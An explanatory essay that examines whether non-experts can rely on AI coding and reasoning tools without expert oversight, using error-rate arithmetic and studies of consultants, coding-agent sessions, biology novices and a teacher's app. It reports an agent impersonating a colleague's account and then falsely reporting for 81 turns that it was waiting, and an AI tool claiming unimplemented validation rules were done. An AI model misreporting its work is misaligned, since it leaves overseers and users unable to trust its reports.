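# Can non-experts use AI coding and reasoning tools without expert oversight? The evidence on error rates and reliance

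## What it means to rely on an AI outside one's own field

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written instructions. People increasingly use them for work in fields they never studied, as when a marketing manager asks for a sales forecast or a lawyer builds a script that searches contracts for missing clauses. Such a person is a non-expert, meaning someone without working knowledge of the output's field, whatever their skill in other fields. A cardiologist who asks for a tax opinion is therefore a non-expert. Expert oversight means that someone with working knowledge of the field reviews the output before anyone relies on it. Often there is no such reviewer. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) reports a survey of 26 marketing and sales professionals, 18 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data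 every day or every week. Business staff like them often have no analyst to turn to for everyday questions.

The simplest tool is the chat assistant, which answers questions in conversation. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which helps greatly on long problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in one go, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. A coding agent follows a person's instructions over many steps, writing, running and changing code, opening files and using other programs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.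 The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours also rose, nearly tenfold.

By late 2026 these tools could do a good deal of skilled work from a short description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, lists installing and testing software, analysing scientific data and building a website from a prompt among its uses. The examples in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) include three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. An entrepreneurship professor, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes giving Fable 5.2 a single prompt to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, with no public instructions to go on, and getting six playable games at the first try. Ability remains uneven, and none of six recent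 models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Domain expertise, programming training and practice with AI

Discussions of experts and novices often conflate three things that a person can have separately. Domain expertise is working knowledge of the task's field. Programming training is the ability to read and write code, and it counts as domain expertise only when the task is about software. Practice with AI is familiarity with the tools, such as knowing what to include with a request and when to start again.

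Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) illustrates how much domain expertise can differ from programming skill. The company had its model Claude read about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and rate how much each person seemed to know about their task. On that scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed in Python is an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at month-end.

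Experience with AI is itself associated with success. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than other users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the kind of use and the country. The longer-standing users may have learned by doing, but they may also have differed from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the comparison.

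Programming experience seems to affect what people do about faulty code more than whether they expect it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and judging it by whether it runs, without reading the code, though some respondents did read it. The sample was split evenly between people with no programming background, novices and professionals. All three groups gave similar answers about how fragile such code is and how often it looks right while hiding deeper problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking had no programming background. When the researchers added each person's habits to the analysis, group membership no longer predicted behaviour. People who regularly wrote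 code without AI checked more often, regardless of group.

Domain expertise also comes in degrees. Knowledge distance is how far a person's own field is from the field of the task. For example, a biologist is closer to statistics than a novelist is, and may recognise some of the mistakes in a statistical analysis.

### Visible and silent errors

Some errors are obvious to anyone, such as a program crash or a negative sales forecast. A silent error is a mistake that leaves the output looking right to someone without domain expertise. Software can contain many silent errors, because code can run from start to finish and still compute the wrong thing. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) classes these as logical bugs, which usually come from mistakes in the algorithm or in how the program processes data.

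*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes a pattern familiar to engineers who use the tools heavily, in which the code suppresses an error and continues with a degraded result. For example, a script that adds up a year's invoices might skip, without warning, every row whose date it cannot read. The total it prints is too low, but nothing on the screen shows this, so a vibe coder who tests the script by running it will conclude that it works.

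The same sort of mistake can be obvious in one case and easy to miss in another. For *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty separate times for a script to estimate the effect of a treatment, then ran each script on 7,700 simulated datasets with known effects. Three scripts crashed. Two of those that ran were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Another was off by about 3, still far too much, but a reader who doesn't know the scale could easily miss the error. The paper attributes the extreme results to conceptual mistakes, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly, in code that ran normally.

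Silent errors also differ in the knowledge needed to spot them. Virk and Liu showed marketing and sales staff AI-written sales analyses and sorted the flaws on this basis. One analysis treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could adjust to raise its own sales, an error a marketer should catch. Another, on growth that lasts for several weeks, compared sales with conditions in the same week instead of earlier ones. Spotting that mistake takes some training in data analysis. A third was supposed to cover prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which any careful reader could notice. A marketer using AI for statistics is therefore a domain expert on only part of the output.

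### The arithmetic of checking

How much wrong work gets through depends on the model and on the person. The error rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the person using them recognises as wrong. People also reject or spoil outputs that were right, which is false correction, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they treat this way. If the person discards whatever they judge to be wrong and accepts the rest, the wrong share of the accepted outputs is

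$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If a model with a 20% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong and 800 are right. A user who catches 30% of the wrong outputs and discards 10% of the right ones accepts 140 wrong outputs and 720 right ones, so about 16% of the 860 accepted outputs are wrong. If the user instead edits the other 80 right outputs into wrong ones and keeps them, the figure rises to 23%. The table varies the model's error rate and the user's catch rate, with *f*, the share of right outputs the user rejects, fixed at 0.1.

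| Error rate (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong share of accepted outputs | Share of rejected outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 16% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% | 30% | 4% | 86% |

In this example, cutting the model's error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the final error rate slightly more than raising the user's detection rate from 30% to 80%. A better model can therefore make up for a weaker checker in terms of error rate, but it also makes that checker's objections less useful, since 86% of the outputs this user rejects from the better model are right. Checking this way lowers the error rate only when the user rejects a larger share of wrong outputs (*d*) than of right ones (*f*). If the two shares are equal, the error rate stays the same and the user has fewer outputs.

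Over-reliance means accepting outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. The user with the 30% detection rate over-relies slightly on a model that is right 80% of the time, accepting 86% of its outputs. With the better model, which is right 95% of the time, the same user accepts 89% of outputs, which is too few. The user misses 70% of the errors with either model, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether people can tell good answers from bad ones.

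The formula's main weakness is that it treats all wrong outputs alike. Suppose each error that gets past the weak checker with the better model does ten times as much harm as each error that gets past the strong checker with the worse model. The error rates are 4% and 5%, but the expected harm per accepted output is then more than seven times higher with the better model. Errors could well become more harmful in this way, since people give larger jobs to more capable tools, as the growth in day-long Codex tasks suggests. Errors may also get harder to detect as models improve. Mollick found that Fable 5.2's weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations (fabricated facts) but lapses of taste and judgment, which the model did not notice itself. If the detection rate falls to 10% because the easy mistakes are gone, and *f* is 0.1, the user's checking achieves nothing.

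### Errors over many steps

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, and small error rates add up. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of an undetected error, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the table, 5% is roughly the error rate that remains after a strong checker reviews a model with a 20% error rate. So even if that checker reviewed every step and each rejected step were redone, the job would still have only about a 60% chance of being free of mistakes. With the weak checker and the same model, the chance would be about one in six.

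Small improvements in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks without error. Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a faultless run drops to a chosen level *s* by dividing the logarithm of *s* by the logarithm of the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of a faultless run, 95% accuracy allows about 14 steps, 99% about 69, and 99.9% about 693. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but neither assumption is reliable. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier steps, ordinary models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models did not show the effect. Agents can also find and repair faults by running their own code, so the formula is too pessimistic for some jobs.

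But a fault has to be noticed before it can be repaired. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and the gap before the failure showed was typically two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so a person reading only those reports would have thought the job was merely slow.

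### Why published error rates are hard to compare

An error rate means little without knowing the task, who judged the outputs, and what total the errors were a share of. The twenty scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected can give error rates from 15% to 100%, depending on what counts as an error. Three crashed, so the rate is 15% if a script only has to run. Counting the five scripts with extreme results as errors too raises it to 40%. Only eight matched the middle-ranking entries that human statisticians had submitted to the same competition ten years earlier, which makes the rate 60% by that standard. None matched the best human entries, so the rate is 100% if that is the requirement.

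Measured success rates depend as much on who judges the work as on the standard used. In Anthropic's coding-agent study, only 15% of sessions by people whom Claude rated as novices at the task counted as a "verified" success, while 77% succeeded at least in part, so the same sessions could be reported as failing 85% or 23% of the time. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit approval. A novice who never writes a test will seldom supply such evidence, so the 15% partly reflects how novices work. But non-experts can also approve work with errors that give no visible sign, so some of the sessions counted as successes may have failed.

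Error rates also depend on the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but about 41% on both a workplace automation benchmark and the company's own data science tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Scores can therefore overstate how well a model will handle a user's vaguer task. The 72% in the study of failed agent runs is a share of failures, so it does not measure how often agents fail.

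Many studies report uplift rather than error rate. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI than people without one. Uplift and error rate can both be high. If people answer 10% of questions correctly without an AI and 60% with one, the uplift is 50 percentage points, but 40% of the answers given with the AI are still wrong.

### Three positions

Some argue that non-experts can do a wide range of work without expert oversight, because current models make few enough errors and automatic checks catch enough of those. Others, drawing on evidence like Anthropic's, hold that people need domain expertise to direct these tools well but don't need programming training. Those who think expert oversight is still needed argue, with support from the results of Perrett and colleagues, that quality varies too much between attempts, and the worst errors are too harmful, to leave the checking to someone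 who cannot recognise them.

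## The case that non-experts can work without expert oversight

For people with no expert to turn to, the realistic alternative to AI is often no help at all. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to small and medium-sized firms, which often cannot find enough specialists. In *GenAI as an ‘exoskeleton’*, a commentary also published by Boston Consulting Group's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, they suggest that AI could let such firms compete with larger ones that got ahead by hiring scarce talent. They cite the economist David Autor, who has argued that AI can enable more workers with some foundational training to make decisions now reserved for elite experts. They concede that AI-assisted workers are no substitute for genuine experts, but think these workers come close enough to do work they could not do before.

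Similar reasoning applies to software. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, point out that hiring developers to build even a simple tool used to cost many customers far more than a subscription. They cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey did not establish whether the home-made tools were reliable. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, people with no programming background associated vibe coding with accessibility and empowerment more than any other group did. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise, with "important caveats", among clinicians with little or no coding experience who built their own health apps.

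If nobody would otherwise do the work, an AI's output has a low bar to clear. Suppose that a right output brings a benefit *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and a share *p* of the outputs that someone relies on are wrong. Relying on them is then better on average than doing without whenever

$$p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, the AI is worth using at any error rate below 50%. If a wrong output does nine times as much harm, the error rate has to be below 10%. For someone who would otherwise attempt the work alone, the AI only has to lower their error rate without making the errors more harmful. On this view, insisting on expert review can do harm, because people who cannot get a review may give up on work that would be worth doing despite the errors.

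Supporters can also point out that most novice sessions in Anthropic's coding-agent study counted as at least partly successful, and that amateurs have used AI to prove mathematical results. Controlled comparisons with experts are more informative because they give trained and untrained people the same tasks.

### Data science by management consultants

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, report a randomized trial that BCG ran on its own consultants in March and April 2024 with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI. The trial tested whether people in non-technical jobs could do data science with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, a model far behind today's. Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 573 began the experiment and 487 finished both of their tasks. One group used ChatGPT after 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to prompt it. The control group could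 not use ChatGPT, but was trained to use Google and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. Forty-four BCG data scientists, also working without AI, provided the benchmark.

Each consultant got two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two sales datasets and picked out the top five customers. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. In the statistics task, they had to correct a flawed analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT produces, interpret plots and work out probabilities. In the prediction task, they had to use historical results of international football matches to build a model of how predictable each match was. The designers chose tasks on which ChatGPT was a useful guide but gave a wrong answer without human help, so the consultants couldn't succeed just by copying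 its answer.

The table gives each group's average distance from the data scientists' average, in percentage points.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 18 |

People with the least coding experience gained most on coding and statistics. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the trial, reports that consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task with ChatGPT and 29% without it. Many of those without it did little more than open the files and tidy the first few columns. With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics, but were 20 points behind on prediction.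 (The paper puts the gain in prediction at 18 points in some places and 17 in others.)

The results for finding errors in the flawed analysis plan especially support the view that non-experts can manage alone. Consultants without ChatGPT scored 42 points below the data scientists, and access to it closed about 39 points of that gap. With its help, people with little statistical training could find faults in model-style output almost as well as professionals. However, the consultants were told that the plan contained errors, a warning that users don't get with an ordinary answer.

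### Mostly right and completely right

The 14-point gap in coding is a difference in the share of steps that consultants got right. A correct program needed ten steps, which the researchers weighted by difficulty. They had originally registered a different main measure, whether a consultant found the task's one correct answer, the right five customers. They switched to scoring steps because only five consultants with ChatGPT, and none without it, found that answer.

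About 3% of the 167 assisted consultants who handed in the coding task produced a correct result, so the error rate by that standard was 97%. A manager who had asked one of them for the company's top five customers would almost certainly have received a wrong list. A program with most of the steps right may still be valuable to a data scientist who can finish it, but that requires an expert. ChatGPT also raised the share of people who handed in the coding task from 78% to about 85%. If nobody checks the work, some of those extra submissions will be wrong answers where there would otherwise have been no answer.

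The 3% result is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report, in the main text or the appendix, how the data scientists did by the same standard. They may have found the task hard too. The published standard errors imply that their coding scores had a standard deviation of roughly 40 points, so at least some of them must have scored well below perfect. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the 97% is due to a lack of expertise and how much to a difficult task with a short deadline.

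On the coding task, the assisted consultants scored 14 points below the data scientists. The standard error was about 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 points behind to 2 points ahead. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so Wiles and colleagues describe the consultants as performing just as well as the data scientists. That description is too strong. Judging by the sample sizes in the appendix, only 31 data scientists did this task, too few to rule out a large gap. On the statistics task, where the estimate was more precise, the consultants' 12-point shortfall was clear.

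The scoring on the prediction task may have been too harsh. The task had no single correct answer, so the researchers measured how far each consultant's figures were from those of the nearest data scientist. The data scientists' own distance was automatically zero, because each was compared with their own answer, and a consultant with a sound but unusual model lost points. Sack and colleagues report that ChatGPT made people 15 points more likely to choose machine-learning methods and apply them properly. It also made them more likely to be misled, because it tended to get the goal wrong when someone pasted in the whole task at once.

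Sack and colleagues note that most consultants are expected to know the basics of data cleaning and often do it with no-code tools, so the participants knew roughly what a correct result should look like. The trial cannot show how people whose work is further from data science, such as nurses, would perform. It also covered only three self-contained exercises and left out the rest of a data science project, such as deciding what to analyse and dealing with the consequences.

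A current model would probably do far better on these tasks and might need no help from the consultant, which strengthens the case for working without an expert. But Wiles and colleagues were studying work that lies just beyond what the model can do alone. Such work still exists, though it is now harder, and consultants may have less to contribute to it than they did to cleaning a sales table, which would weaken the case. The 2024 percentages don't show which effect is larger.

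### Beating experts on biology tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI evaluation company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, goes further and reports novices who outscored experts. It compared novices who could use several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of the 57 participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, nearly always just one each, either with AI or without. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models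 date from 2025 and include OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) of those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The headline result presents this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but accuracy rose by a smaller factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large improvement, but the assisted novices were still wrong about 83% of the time. By the inequality above, relying on their answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good.

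Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and assisted novices beat the experts on three. Both groups scored low. The novices averaged 41% and the experts 31% on one set, and 28% and 22% on another. On the set where the experts did better, they scored 33% and the novices 25%. These tests are extremely difficult, so matching the experts on them does not mean that novices are reliable.

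The experts also had much less time, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half on questions of the same kind. The experts could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of the models from the benefit of the extra time, and it does not show that an assisted novice would beat an expert who had an hour or the same models. Supporters of unsupervised use can reasonably reply that a busy specialist who agrees to look something over may well give it only 15 minutes. But that specialist would be reviewing an existing answer, and the study did not test how well experts do that.

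On most of the tests, a model working alone got the best score, and the gap could be large. Models scored 49% and assisted novices 25% on one test, and 61% and 42% on another. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. These results lend some support to the view that the models are good enough to use without an expert, since the models' own ability is higher than the novices' scores suggest. But they weaken the case that a non-expert's judgment can replace an expert's, because on most of these tests the person's involvement seems to have lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

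All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, where 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models came from the same period as those in the computer-based study, so the much smaller benefit probably has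 more to do with the work, which required manual skill and the right materials as well as correct answers. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Confidence and knowledge after using the tools

Non-experts working alone must decide when to trust the model, which would be easier if using it taught them either the subject or the model's limits. The BCG trial tested for both. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked everyone five technical questions to be answered without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better overall than the control group. Its results on individual questions ranged from about 5 points above the control group's to 7.5 points below, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. People who had just done the coding task scored no higher on the coding question than people who had not. Wiles and colleagues compare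 the tool to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer extra strength only while it is on. This was a severe test, because the consultants had spent at most 90 minutes on a task and did not know that questions would follow. The results are therefore weak evidence about what months of practice would do.

Using ChatGPT made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. Before and after the tasks, the researchers described a set of small problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. The ChatGPT users and the control group began with similar confidence. The later set had seven problems, including finding the best next move in noughts and crosses and splitting a restaurant bill, and GPT-4 could solve three of them. For each of the four it could not solve, the control group was already far too optimistic, putting the chance of success at 65% to 75%, and the ChatGPT users put it 5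 to 10 percentage points higher. Of the three problems it could solve, the ChatGPT users were clearly more confident than the control group about only one.

This finding has limits, because the problems had nothing to do with the consultants' tasks, and stating a probability is not the same as accepting a wrong answer. The ChatGPT group had also just been trained to get good results from the tool, which could by itself have produced some of the optimism. Consultants who had overrated ChatGPT before the experiment still gained a great deal from it, only slightly less than the others. Even so, BCG does not advise unsupervised work. Sack and colleagues recommend giving generalists easy access to an expert and reviewing their output regularly, because an overconfident generalist may not know when to ask for help.

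The results of the biology studies are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues asked novices how sure they were of their own answers, and the confidence of those with AI matched their accuracy more closely. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without AI, so both groups were wrong more often than right even when they felt certain. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Perhaps seeing experiments fail for weeks corrects people's expectations in a way that 90 minutes with a spreadsheet does not.

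### A teacher's school-trip app

The argument is probably most appealing for software that people make for their own use, because they can try it out and put up with its faults. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) describe an app for managing school trips that one of them, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, made with Google's AI Studio. She wrote most of a detailed description in Romanian, covering which students belong to which class, who has signed up for a trip and who has paid. The tool took about seven minutes to produce a working web app in good Romanian, with a sensible database and plausible sample data. It also did some things she hadn't asked for, such as adding a column for each child's payment status.

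The app also had many faults. The description said that every student must have been born after 2013 and be at least six years old at enrolment. The app enforced the birth-year limit when a user picked a date from the calendar, but accepted any typed date, even one in the future. Changing a child's date of birth did not update the age on the screen. The app allowed trips dated in the year 1. The list of students who had not paid on time showed everyone who had signed up, and the headings in a table of trip totals were one column too far to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong labels. Yet the app's summary listed the age and birth-year rules as implemented. A teacher who trusted that summary and always used the calendar might not have discovered the problem for months.

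Faults like these are common. *FlowCheck* (2026) had three coding systems each build four web applications, then extend and revise them. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, but the teacher had a good deal of it. Her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements to her description to reduce the risk of serious bugs, and inspected the database design and the queries. She was also a skilled user of Microsoft's database program Access and had completed an online course in Google's AI tools. The bugs they found are not yet fixed. The pair plan to give the tool a list of them and report on the new version in a later paper. The case does suggest that a careful non-programmer can find many faults by using a program. The teacher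 tested how the app behaved, and the date problems are the sort of fault such testing turns up.

A single case cannot show how often other people would succeed, and the wider literature is little help. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews academic and informal writing on the subject. Of the 144 sources relevant to the question of audience, 78% are aimed at novices or non-programmers. But the review could not report how the results of novices and experts differ, because it recorded each source's intended audience without comparing the two groups.

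Testing took the pair more than 24 hours, roughly 200 times as long as the tool had needed to build the app. For comparison, the computer scientist made his own version in Access in about four hours, though that would have needed testing too. Malo and colleagues count verification, maintenance and the expected cost of failure as part of the cost of building software, and leave open whether more capable agents reduce these as well as the cost of writing the code. A teacher with no computer scientist to help would have had to spend days on testing, use the app with its faults, or go back to a paper list.

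## The case that domain expertise matters more than programming training

The Bucharest teacher did not need to read her app's code to know that a pupil cannot have been born in the future. A middle position holds that people can do without programming training as long as they have this kind of understanding of the problem they are solving. A coding agent can write the code, but someone still has to tell it what the program should do, including in awkward cases, and recognise a wrong result.

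People who use coding agents seem to do most of the planning and leave most of the execution to the agent. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had its model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. If work usually divides this way, understanding the problem should affect the results more than knowing how to program.

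### What the accountant knows

Anthropic's example of an accountant who has never used Python shows how this could work. Reconciliation means comparing a company's books with another record, such as a bank statement, and explaining every difference. Suppose the agent writes a script that pairs up payments month by month. If the company enters a payment on 31 March and the bank enters it on 2 April, it will look like a missing payment in March and an unexplained one in April. An accountant expects such timing differences at every month-end, so they know where to look and can tell the agent which rule to follow. A programmer who doesn't know accounting could read every line, confirm that the script pairs payments by month, and see nothing wrong.

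The accountant can also test the script without reading it, for example by running it on a month they have already reconciled by hand. But this won't reveal faults that don't affect the figures, such as leaving a copy of the bank details in a folder the whole company can open. Like the marketers in Virk and Liu's study, the accountant is a domain expert on only part of the output. The middle position is therefore most convincing for programs whose faults show up in results the person already knows how to judge. It is much less convincing for security, where a fault may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

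### Success in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence for this position is Anthropic's study of about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated people's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

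The model also inferred the person's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as their vocabulary and the documents they mentioned. The researchers told it not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing contract clauses counts as a lawyer.

A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence of success and the model judged that the person had done what they set out to do. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained solid evidence of a problem, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. The researchers called a session abandoned if it hit trouble, failed and produced no code. They compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else.

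| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

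Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only a little better than intermediates, so a working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. The figures for troubled sessions are harder to compare, because novices and experts were probably stuck on different problems. Experts hit trouble less often, and the estimated value of the work in troubled sessions roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. If the experts' problems were harder, the table may understate how much better they are at recovering.

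Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of that gap reflects differences in the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model. After controlling for these, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, this compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% in the raw figures.

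Occupation made much less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group on verified success. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though perhaps only because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Both software and non-software users improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap in verified success stayed the same.

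Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem, not on whether they have trained in coding. The occupational figures don't quite establish this, because a person's job is a poor guide to whether they can program. Many scientists and financial analysts write code every week, and people who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues. Success rates might also be similar across occupations because people outside software tend to ask for simpler programs.

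The expertise ratings also partly measure programming knowledge. More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, where expertise at the task often means expertise in software. Anthropic illustrated the rating scale with paraphrased conversations from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, and its example of an expert is someone with deep knowledge of the codebase and the technical environment. Some of the gap between novices and experts must therefore come from differences in programming knowledge. A cleaner test would include only people who cannot program and compare the success rates of those who know the subject of the task and those who don't.

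### What the success measure can miss

The evidence behind a verified success, including passing tests, does not rule out silent errors. If the accountant's agent writes a script based on the false assumption that payments always match within a month, it may well base its test on the same assumption, and the faulty script will pass. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code or threw it away.

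Novices probably approve more faulty work than experts do but also write fewer tests, so their habits could bias the comparison in either direction. But novices still did about 14 points worse on the looser measure of at least partial success, which doesn't require tests or approval. Differences in how they check work therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

A more basic problem is that the model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert for asking, and the tests then provide the evidence for a verified success. If a session goes badly because the user has misunderstood something, Claude will probably correct them, which also lowers their expertise rating. The two measures would therefore be somewhat correlated even if subject knowledge made no difference, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap this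 correlation explains.

The ratings are also hard to check. Automatic records of code changes agreed with the model in more than 90% of the sessions it had labelled as creating or modifying code, but these records cannot show whether a user was an expert. To check its ratings of expertise, Anthropic relies partly on agreement with a stronger model, which it found in the majority of sessions. It says the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to serve as a standard. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people in any occupation can use it successfully. However, it reports that people with no expertise get far less from the tool, a finding unlikely to help sales. It has published the full text of its classifiers, so outside researchers could try them with other raters on public sessions like those in *SWE-chat*.

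Even if the measures are sound, they are better evidence of how well people direct an agent than of how well they check its work. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students on a programming course who had completed a project with coding agents. Of these, 61% believed they could write instructions that led the agent to the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could judge whether its code was correct. The students had some programming training, and most had worked in software development. An accountant with no such training would presumably feel even less able to judge the code, and would have to judge the results instead.

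### The "GenAI wall" at IG

An experiment at IG, a British online trading company, avoids several of these problems because the researchers knew each person's job in advance and people graded the work. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI lets people do the core work of another occupation, and whether it helps less the further that work is from what they already know. Participants planned and wrote articles for the company's website. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the 78 participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists. The marketers worked in a related field but did not write articles themselves, and the technologists had no background in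 marketing or writing.

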